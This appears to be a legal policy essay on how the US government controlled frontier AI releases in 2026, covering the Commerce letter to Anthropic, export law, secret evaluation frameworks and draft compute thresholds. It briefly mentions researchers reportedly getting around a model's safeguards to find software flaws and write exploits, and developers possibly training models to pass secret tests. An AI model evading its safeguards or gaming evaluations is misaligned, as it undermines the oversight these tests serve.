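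The framework's secrecy matters less if the framework is really voluntary. If a developer can ignore the seven pages without consequences, they are closer to a private invitation than to a law, and Fuller's tests hardly apply. By August, though, developers had already seen the government withdraw one company's models from the market.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it needs a licence for a specified transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A typical letter requires licences for dealings with particular customers, and a broader public restriction often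 follows. A private letter makes sense when officials discover that a Chinese factory is supplying a weapons programme, because it can stop the next shipment while they write a general rule, without warning the factory to find another supplier.

The June letter was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply.

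Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An online service may know a customer's email address and payment card, but it has little reason to record citizenship. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. The company could therefore obey in time only by doing much more than the letter required, so the deadline comes close to failing the test of possibility.

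The restriction lasted eighteen days. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. BIS lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two provisions. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

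Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the letter well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government over the letter on 23 June, makes software for litigators and has employees in Canada. The statute requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

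Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a more basic doubt about whether access to the model is an export at all. Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also covers a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives a foreign colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this much like sending the design to the colleague's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model's parameters and code stay on the company's servers.

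BIS's earlier positions suggest that this is not an export. It wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. It also treated remote access to computing as outside its rules in three advisory opinions, including the 2009 and 2014 opinions that data-centre operators relied on. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June.

The government could argue that foreign users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, using its answers to train their own model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But export law already allows a similar risk with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which runs on a computer. A patient person can reconstruct much of the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition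 of a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a model's answer more strictly, since it usually reveals much less.

Another argument, from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, is that some individual answers might be controlled technology. If a foreign user asked how to build a restricted device and received working instructions, the company would have released those instructions, whether or not it had released the model. This is probably the best argument for some control over access, but it would support restricting dangerous answers. The letter named whole models and did not identify which controlled items they would help anyone make.

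Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize BIS to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacks the power now, but that is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubts about a power that already exists. BIS's own opinions matter more. Anyone who read them on 11 June, together with the regulations and the new executive order, would have concluded that Anthropic could offer its models to foreign customers without a licence. The company would have been wrong to rely on the published law, which makes this a serious failure of congruence.

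The courts may never settle the question. BIS withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which may have left the court with little to decide. The company's founder later submitted a statement supporting Protect Democracy's case (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*).

### One company or a general standard?

An order to close a single café at nine fails the test of generality if the council issued it because it dislikes the owner. If the café has a gas leak, the order applies a general safety rule to the only business breaking it. For the June letter, the comparable question is whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were dangerous in a way that other companies' models were not.

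The government was concerned that researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which could have let users find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. According to Just Security, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The four House members asked Commerce whether it had tested every model against the same standard, and whether unrestricted models had similar abilities. By publishing even a short comparison, Commerce could have answered the charge that it was singling out one company.

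That charge had some basis. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two sides were already in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials feared the models or disliked the company. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which suggests that officials were worried about a type of capability. The evidence does not prove a bad motive, but without a published standard, officials who acted for good reasons cannot easily show that they did.

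Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the government had assessed the risk itself, through the Commerce Department's testing centre. He also said that "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications. That exemption is reasonable for a letter about one suspicious shipment, but in June it meant that Commerce could withdraw two products worldwide with fewer formal checks than it would need to license a single export.

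The government's strongest argument is urgency. The models were already in public use, and if the danger was real, each hour of delay gave attackers more time. No existing rule dealt with such a case, and drafting one would have taken weeks. Congress had also given Commerce broad powers over exports, so officials were at least stretching a lawful authority, though a court might have found that they had exceeded it.

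Some critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects to the secrecy, the lack of clear authority from Congress and the administration's record of punishing opponents. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process that Congress sets out in law.

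Urgency explains why Commerce sent a letter before it wrote a rule, but not why it kept the letter private once Anthropic had switched the models off. By then, customers around the world had lost a service, and there was no shipment left for a warning to disrupt. Those customers could read the order only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Urgency also does not explain why Commerce issued no general rule afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control in a category of its export list reserved for new technologies, which would show every developer what level of capability worried the government.

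### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to make the model widely available, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for users. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light", and the model came out the next day.

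The thirteen-day delay was much easier on customers than withdrawing a product they already used. But the government's request to OpenAI is harder to assess legally than the letter to Anthropic. The letter cites legal provisions, and a customer can ask a court whether they justify it. OpenAI's decision to wait created no order that anyone could challenge, and the company's own announcement was the main public record of the request. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government applied a standard correctly if it never published one.

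Whether OpenAI had a real choice is open to interpretation. It may have agreed with the government about the risk, or wanted good relations. But it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. By then other companies were co-operating too. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

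Critics with different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of OpenAI's announcement, argued that the order had established an involuntary approval system while calling it voluntary. An earlier analysis in Just Security expected courts to stop any compulsory scheme quickly, because the executive order invoked no statute to support one. That may be true of a formal requirement, but a court cannot easily stop a scheme of requests if every company agrees to them.

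In a narrow sense, officials have not contradicted the order's text. The licensing clause provides only that this part of the order does not *authorize* a compulsory system, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have. Commerce based the June letter on export law, so it could use those powers the following week without breaching the order. But a developer reading the licensing clause on 2 June would reasonably have taken it as an assurance that it could release a model without permission. The government could have avoided this by adding that BIS might still restrict a model under export law and specifying in what circumstances.

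A careful developer has to treat the secret framework as binding once the head of BIS has said what may happen to companies that stay outside it. For any company that has not seen the text, the framework then fails almost completely to meet the requirement that rules be published.

### Eighteen months of an unenforced rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was public, but officials had announced that they would not apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, the parameters of a trained model, which covered only the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. BIS delayed most of the duties until 15 May. It noted that Congress wants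 export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and that companies would need time to study this one.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. The regulations themselves did not change. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS would tell its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future". Pillsbury writes that companies had to make compliance decisions based on their own view of the risk, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

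Suppose an American exporter had orders from two data centres in Malaysia in June 2025, one owned by a Malaysian company and the other by a Chinese company's subsidiary. Under the text of the Diffusion Rule, both sales needed a licence. The announcement seemed to let the exporter supply the Malaysian company, since only the Diffusion Rule had required a licence for that sale.

The other order was more difficult. Since November 2023, a separate provision had required a licence for sales to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into another section of the regulations. If officials were ignoring everything the rule had changed, it was unclear whether they were also ignoring the relocated requirement. A lawyer could argue that the requirement survived because it predated the rule. But for those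 chips it now appeared only where the Diffusion Rule had put it, and BIS had disowned that rule.

BIS answered more than a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes it as having received questions about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said the requirement had applied throughout, so the exporter had needed a licence for the Chinese-owned data centre. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have made a mistake to consider reporting themselves. The guidance temporarily allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, which limited the damage but could not help an exporter that had already shipped them.

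A replacement seemed close in early 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it about two weeks later. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in the remote-access rule of November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS still kept parts of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for manufacturing chips and the worldwide reach of a provision that extends American controls to some chips made abroad with American technology. A company that had assumed the whole rule would be dropped would have been wrong about both provisions.

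The decision not to enforce is fairly easy to defend. Making exporters apply for thousands of licences under a rule the government intended to abolish would have been wasteful, and agencies always have to choose where to spend their enforcement budgets. BIS also announced the decision publicly, which is much better than quietly ignoring some violations and punishing others. The mismatch between the rule's text and official practice made the sale to the Malaysian company easier.

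That benefit was insecure, however. A press release telling officials not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, and the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so an exporter had to consider whether a later administration would enforce the rule. A cautious bank financing the same sale might have insisted on a licence anyway. The lack of congruence was partial, and less serious than in the June letter, but it lasted much longer than necessary. Congress exempts export controls from the usual public-comment procedures, so BIS could have formally suspended the rule within weeks, with a short notice listing every provision still in force.

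### What may stay secret?

When BIS told its officials to ignore the Diffusion Rule, it also told exporters, who changed their behavior in response. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen examined this effect in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), an article about criminal law. Conduct rules govern how the public behaves, and decision rules govern how officials respond to that behavior. Dan-Cohen imagined a world of "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials sit in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only the rules meant for it.

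His main example is duress. Lawmakers may want people to resist threats meant to make them commit crimes, but also want judges to excuse someone who gave in to a terrible threat. If everyone knows about the excuse, some people may give in too easily. In the imaginary world, the public would hear only "do not commit this crime", while judges would also hear "excuse those who acted under duress". In real life, people learn how courts decide cases, but governments can still publicize some instructions to officials less than others.

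The distinction helps divide up the information in a framework for reviewing models. A developer needs any information that would change what it does in good faith, and officials need a reason to withhold that information. The rest matters only to the people running the tests.

| Information | How an honest developer would use it | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and methods of attack | It has no proper use for them before the test. | Attackers could copy the methods, and developers could train models to pass. |
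| Capability level at which a model is covered | It could plan for a review, or build a less capable model. | Developers might aim just below it, and foreign governments would learn what worries the NSA. |
| Names of trusted partners | It may need them for a release, but could receive them privately. | Thieves would know whom to attack to reach an unreleased model. |
| Criteria for choosing partners | It could propose suitable customers. | Applicants might tailor their applications. |
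| Time limits, decision-makers and legal authority | It could schedule a release, supply evidence and object to a decision. | Very little. |

The case for keeping the test questions secret is good, especially if they include real flaws that nobody has fixed. Protect Democracy accepted this when it left the classified benchmarks out of its request. Whether to keep the capability level secret is harder to decide. Publishing the exact level might help a foreign intelligence service or encourage developers to hide what their models can do. But the level is a conduct rule in Dan-Cohen's sense, because developers would build and schedule models differently if they knew it.

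His example also offers less support for a secret threshold than it first seems to. The excuse of duress is a form of leniency that the public does not hear about. Someone who obeys the announced rule loses nothing by not knowing about the excuse, and someone who breaks it may be treated more leniently than they expected. A secret threshold instead adds a burden, because a developer that followed every published rule could still find that it should have gone through a review.

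The White House has also, oddly, disclosed the framework to leading companies but not to their smaller competitors, Congress or the public. Fear that companies will game the framework cannot explain this, since the companies that know it have the most powerful models and the most to gain from exploiting it. Officials may trust them to keep it from foreign governments, but a document that several competing companies know about is no longer a well-kept secret, and withholding it from everyone else mostly protects those companies' advantage.

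The case for secrecy is weakest for procedures and legal authority. The government can state which statute it relies on without disclosing its lawyers' advice, as agencies do whenever they publish a regulation. The public also needs to know the criteria for trusted partners, even though most people will never apply to become one. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets one political party's national committee use the latest models before an election and refuses the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders currently couldn't find out if it had.

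Senators have proposed a way to separate the two kinds of information. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the government's unpredictable treatment of new models. In the letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they ask for a public framework in statute so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road". In the meantime, they request an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The administration could likewise publish the procedures from its seven pages and put the benchmark in a classified annex.

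## What uncertainty does to compliance and legitimacy

A developer that cannot find out what standard officials will apply still has to decide how much to spend on testing and security. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed that this uncertainty can lead a company to comply too much or too little, although defenders of vague laws often expect it to make companies cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985) had already worked out much of the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

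### Too much care, or none

Uncertainty about how strict a standard is can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to take care. A careless company may escape punishment if the standard turns out to be lenient, but each extra precaution also improves a company's chance of meeting the standard. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the penalty.

Suppose a regulator fines any developer that spends less on safety than the law requires. If everyone knows the standard is $10 million, the developer can spend $10 million and avoid the fine, or spend nothing and pay it. Spending $4 million or $9 million would be a waste, because the developer would pay the fine anyway. Spending $10 million is cheaper whether the fine is $12 million or $20 million.

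Now suppose the standard may lie anywhere from 5 to 15 with equal chance, and the developer must choose before it finds out. If it spends an amount $c$ in that range, its chance of falling short is $(15-c)/10$. With a fine of $K$, its expected total cost is

$$c + K \times \frac{15-c}{10}$$

| Spending on safety | Chance of a fine | Expected cost, fine of 12 | Expected cost, fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
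| 0 | 100% | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 100% | 17 | 25 |
| 10 | 50% | 16 | 20 |
| 15 | 0% | 15 | 15 |

The first 5 million spent gives no protection, because the standard is at least that high. Each further million cuts the chance of a fine by ten percentage points, which saves 2 million on average if the fine is 20 million and 1.2 million if it is 12 million. Both savings exceed the million spent, so a developer that spends more than 5 million minimizes its costs by spending 15 million. If the fine is 20 million, this is the cheapest choice overall, and the developer spends 50% more than it would under the known standard. If the fine is 12 million, spending nothing and paying the fine is cheaper.

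Raising the fine cannot produce the right amount of care in this example. The developer spends nothing if the fine is below 15 and spends 15 if it is above. If the regulator instead published guidance that narrowed the range to between 9 and 11, the developer would spend 11 under either fine. The regulator could also make the standard more lenient but leave it just as vague. If the standard might lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the developer would spend 10 under either fine. Calfee and Craswell discuss this kind of correction but warn that very little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects what courts do.

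The example assumes that the regulator catches every shortfall, charges the same fine for small and large ones, and lets the developer continue after paying. It also assumes the developer knows the odds, wants only to minimize its expected cost, and gains nothing else from being safe. If the regulator caught only half the shortfalls, a fine of 20 would cost a careless developer 10 on average, and under the uncertain standard the developer would spend nothing on safety. If officials could withdraw a product worldwide, as they did with Anthropic's models, the loss might be large enough to make excessive caution more likely.

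Calfee and Craswell's general model replaces the fixed fine with damages that depend on the harm. Let $x$ measure how risky a company's behaviour is, $L(x)$ the harm it can expect to cause, and $F(x)$ the chance that a court will find it liable. If a liable company pays for all the harm, then at the level of risk that is best for society, $x^*$, it has a reason to be more careful still when

$$F'(x^*)\,L(x^*) > [1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*)$$

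The left side is what the company gains from slightly lowering its chance of having to pay full damages. The right side is the additional harm it can ignore because it may escape liability. If a liable company pays only for the harm beyond what lawful behaviour would have caused, it pays almost nothing when it narrowly breaks the rule. The left side then disappears, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

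Making companies pay for all the harm they cause does not guarantee enough care either. In a version of the model where courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, Calfee and Craswell found that too little care was most likely when the right level of risk was close to zero, which is worrying for laws against catastrophes. They also found that companies that dislike risk have more reason to be overcautious. This would not change the choices in the numerical example, because paying 12 for certain is better than paying 15 for certain.

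Uncertainty also costs companies money, whatever they do about safety. The developer in the example pays 10 under the known standard and either 12 or 15 under the uncertain one. With a fine of 20, it would even prefer a known standard of 14 to an uncertain one that averages 10. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when uncertainty increases a little, this kind of loss usually matters more to a company than the slight change in its behaviour. They think this explains why large corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

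*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* also shows that uncertainty can help a company that acts only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a company has little to lose by asking, and an unpredictable regulator may approve something that a predictable one would have refused. Uncertainty is less likely to help a data-centre operator that has to build a hall before it knows whether BIS will license the chips, because an unexpected refusal then costs it much more than an application.

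### Bunching below a sharp line

Under the known standard of 10, the developer spends exactly 10, even if one more million would make its model much safer. Economists use the term "bunching" for this clustering at a legal line. If the line sets how much care to take, bunching is mostly what the regulator wanted. It is more of a problem when the line determines who has any duties, because companies can avoid the duties by staying just outside it.

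The best-known evidence comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council to represent its staff, form a health and safety committee and share profits, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Many firms reported 49 employees and far fewer reported 50.

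On logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls in a straight line as firm size increases. In France the line had a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above, then continued at a lower level. From that downward shift, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties that apply from 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages do not fall easily. They estimated that the loss would be 1.3 per cent if wages were fully flexible.

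These figures measure the total cost of the duties, including the cost to firms far above the threshold, so they do not show how much a vaguer threshold would have saved. But firms just below the threshold did change their behaviour. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* reports that they used fewer part-time workers, hired more skilled staff, invested more and sometimes split into smaller entities. According to ITIF (2021), an American think tank, a study of more than 150,000 French firms found that the threshold also discouraged innovation, measured by patent applications, among firms just below it.

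Some of the French bunching came from firms under-reporting their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which employers cannot easily manipulate, and the peak at 49 employees vanished. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50 to 70 per cent as their actual size approached 50 employees. Employers risked little, because the tax authorities did not generally use the reported figure to calculate tax and false declarations went unpunished in practice.

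Under-reporting also seems to have worked. The legal duty to have a works council depended on a complicated measure of full-time staff, but the share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* headcount reached 50, not when the legal measure did. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the cost of the rules. Garicano and colleagues have a partial answer, since their estimate depends more on the lower number of firms throughout the range above 50 than on the peak at 49, and they found similar results in other employment data.

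Developers count their own training compute, and the European Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error. A cluster of reported totals just below $10^{25}$ FLOP might therefore reflect how developers counted, and regulators could not tell from the reports alone whether it did.

The evidence of bunching is clearest for AI chips, because designers can set a chip's performance precisely. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card exceeded the American limit of 4,800 TPP by about 10 per cent. Nvidia then made a version for China with a TPP of 4,707, or 98 per cent of the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800* reports that Nvidia's A800 connected to other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, and that Intel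 and AMD reportedly pursued similar strategies.

Nvidia openly said that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*. A secret limit would have made it harder to design chips to meet it, but it would also have left honest exporters unsure which chips they could sell.

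Nobody has shown comparable bunching in training compute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies to stay just below California's compute threshold or its revenue limit. Epoch AI names two models trained with just under $10^{25}$ FLOP, Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, but two models are too few to show bunching, and Meta released Llama-3 70B in April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force.

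Bunching in training compute would also be hard to detect. The French researchers had exact headcounts for many thousands of firms, while researchers studying AI have a few dozen large models. Epoch AI notes that several developers disclose too little for it to estimate their compute directly. The typical error in a compute estimate may be larger than the gap between a model's compute and the threshold.

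The French results suggest which developers might keep their training runs just below a threshold. A company planning to use $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could cut its run by a tenth and lose little capability, but one that needs $10^{26}$ to compete with the leaders could avoid the European duties only by giving up the project. France's most productive firms likewise grew past 50 employees and bore the cost. A sharp threshold is therefore most likely to change the plans of second-tier companies, whose models usually give regulators less reason to worry.

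### Does fair treatment make people obey?

People may obey the law to avoid penalties, but also because they believe an authority is entitled to their obedience, which is one meaning of legitimacy. If secret or arbitrary decisions destroy that belief, officials will have to rely more on inspections and fines.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied this belief in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in 1984 and questioned 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked whether people felt obliged to obey the law, whether they supported the police and courts, and how those authorities had treated them.

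People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, a fair procedure increased legitimacy more than a favourable result did. The second interview let Tyler account for what people had thought a year earlier. But he still relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and he did not control how officials treated them. Someone already inclined to respect authority may both obey the law and remember a police officer as fair.

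*Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) reviewed later research on policing and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment reduces crime. The review found more encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with fair procedures improves people's opinions of the police. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly argues that three decades of research have convincingly linked perceptions of fairness with legitimacy, but have provided little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer will substantially improve public co-operation.

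Experiments test cause and effect better. In a doctoral thesis, Posch analysed a randomized trial of police encounters in Scotland and several online experiments with British and American participants, and reached conclusions more favourable to Tyler's theory. However, online experiments usually measure what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do when obeying the law is expensive.

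There is much less research on companies. *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's study of nursing home inspections in Australia, found that homes tended to comply better afterwards when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. A nursing home under regular inspection resembles an AI developer more closely than a motorist does, but its manager can personally correct much of what an inspector finds. In a large developer, the lawyer who meets the regulator, the engineer who runs the tests and the executive who sets the release date may be three people with different views of the government.

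A company also has no feelings of obligation. Its executives may obey an order they think is illegitimate because disobeying would ruin the company, or resist one they think is legitimate because a rival is about to release a better model. Tyler's findings probably apply best to the individuals who decide how frank to be with regulators. An engineer who trusts an agency may mention a worrying result that the agency's forms don't cover. Because there are only a few frontier developers, even one such conversation could matter, but researchers also can't test the theory statistically on so few.

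The evidence is therefore too weak to predict that a fairer licensing procedure would make developers comply more. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* suggests valuing fair treatment for its own sake and expecting less from it as a way to reduce crime. Fuller's argument from reciprocity supports fair treatment on similar grounds, because it concerns what a government owes the people it regulates, whether or not they would obey anyway.

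### How discretion might reduce compliance

Companies have several ways to respond to unpredictable officials other than by breaking the law openly.

If officials can change the outcome of a case, a company may gain more from lobbying them than from taking care. Suppose the developer facing a fine of 20 could reduce it to 12 by spending 2 on lobbying. Under the uncertain standard, it would lobby and spend nothing on safety, at a total cost of 14 instead of 15. Under the known standard of 10, it would have no reason to lobby, because it could avoid the fine by spending 10 on safety.

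There is good evidence that discretion attracts bargaining, as it did over Nvidia's sales to China in 2025. The evidence that bargaining reduces compliance is weak, since Nvidia could negotiate and still obey every rule. Companies may also lobby to get a clearer rule, as Baker and Raskolnikov describe, and a clearer rule would help companies with less influence too.

**Litigation.** Unclear rules give companies arguments to use in court. General Electric, for example, escaped a fine because it had not had fair warning. If the developer in the example thought it had a 40 per cent chance of doing the same, a fine of 20 would cost it 12 on average, before legal fees, and it would stop spending on safety. There is moderate evidence that discretion leads to lawsuits, but a customer and a non-profit brought the two main cases over the American government's actions in the summer of 2026, while Anthropic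 obeyed the order it received. A lawsuit can improve compliance in the long run if the court settles what the law means.

A company that does not know how officials will use its information has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Data-centre operators who are unsure whether BIS regards their old rentals as lawful are in this position. The effect is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak. The French firms that under-reported their size were avoiding a numerical threshold that officials rarely checked, so they are better evidence of the danger of relying on unchecked reports than of the danger of discretion.

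Recent events suggest that fear of the government can lead companies to disclose more, at least in the short term. After the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI told officials which customers would get its new model first, and Google gave them early access to one of its models. But outsiders can see only what companies share, and a company afraid of an unpredictable regulator may also decide not to run tests if it would have to share the results. That would be worse than a late filing, because nobody would have the information.

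The evidence is weakest for the claim that uncertainty drives companies abroad. Manus moved from China to Singapore, but that alone does not show that official discretion caused the move, and Chinese officials still blocked its sale to Meta. Moving often brings little relief, because American export controls still apply to chips in other countries and the AI Act covers models that foreign companies sell in the European Union. Brookings expects companies to avoid running different safety practices in different American states, which suggests that leaving California would not free them from its law either. A cloud provider choosing a site for its next data centre has more freedom than a developer whose staff and customers are already in one place, so if unpredictable licensing does drive business away, the effect may appear first in where companies build data centres.

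## Drafting a threshold and a licence that meet the tests

Much of the uncertainty that makes companies overspend, lobby or keep quiet comes from gaps that a careful drafter could fill. The sample rule below is meant to fill them. It requires developers of the largest models to test them, secure them and report incidents. Its purpose is to find dangerous capabilities when they first appear, so its threshold should rise as the largest models grow. A law that requires developers to get permission before releasing a model needs further safeguards, as does a power to withdraw a model in an emergency.

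### A model threshold rule

> 1. A developer has duties under this law if it trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It counts only the operations that produced the released model's parameters, including all attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and the operations that prepared the training data.

This clause helps the rule meet the clarity test. The regulator would also publish a counting manual with worked examples and an estimate of the compute used to train each popular open-weight model, so that a company adapting one could tell whether its own work took the total past the threshold. The drawback of "nothing else" is that if a developer finds a cheaper way to train, the law would not cover it until the regulator revises the list.

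The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, uses the same number, but its counting rule is flawed because it covers changes that may involve no training. The rule includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the parameters.

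> 2. The regulator publishes the evaluations it uses, the conditions for running them and the cutoff score. Only results from these evaluations can make the rules apply to a model below the compute threshold or exempt a model above it. The regulator decides within 45 days of receiving the results, and any new duties begin after it informs the developer.

Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the regulator is concerned about models that can complete more than half of them. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50 per cent would complete 269 or more about one time in twenty, so the regulator could cover models that complete at least 269 and exempt those that complete 231 or fewer. Between those scores, the compute count would determine whether a model was covered. This gives developers clarity and advance notice, but a few models with true success rates slightly above 50 per cent would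 escape, and a capable model could be on sale for 45 days before any duties applied to it.

The rules should also set a consequence for the regulator missing its deadline to decide on an exemption. The developer could then suspend the expensive duties but would still have to secure the model and report incidents.

> 3. Before training, a developer may ask the regulator how to count a planned run. The regulator answers within 30 days, and the answer binds the regulator for that run if the developer described the plan accurately. The regulator publishes each ruling without the developer's name or trade secrets.

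The US tax authority gives taxpayers such rulings. BIS's advisory opinions have not given data-centre operators the same certainty about their past rentals. A binding answer supports congruence, and publishing it lets other developers learn from it. The clause takes up staff time, and some developers will submit several versions of a plan to find one that falls just outside the law. A fee for each extra version would discourage that.

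> 4. A developer owes no penalty for failing to notice that a run had crossed the threshold if it made a written estimate by the published method before training and updated it every month. Once the developer's records show that the run will cross the threshold, the developer has 14 days to notify the regulator and 60 days to meet the other duties.

This safe harbour helps the rule pass the test of possibility, because developers cannot perform a duty if careful measurement did not show that they had it. But it also gives them a reason to underestimate their compute. French employers under-reported their size when nobody checked, so developers should have to keep records of chip use that an auditor can compare with a cloud provider's bills.

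The FRONTIER Act protects reasonable, good-faith statements in a developer's transparency report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would make large AI companies maintain a way to shut down their systems, excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. Neither Act clearly protects a developer that miscounts its compute in good faith.

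> 5. A stricter rule applies only to training runs that begin at least 180 days after the regulator publishes it. A run already under way stays under the earlier rule for up to a year.

The FRONTIER Act also requires 180 days' notice of a change to its thresholds. That is too short by itself for a nine-month project, because a developer that began the day before publication would still be working when the new rule took effect. If the rule in force when a run starts applied to the whole run, the change would not affect that developer's run. A developer might then start a token run to keep the old rule, but the law could prevent this by treating a run as begun only once it has used 5 per cent of its planned compute. Incident reporting and other duties that do not depend on how a developer trains its models could start sooner.

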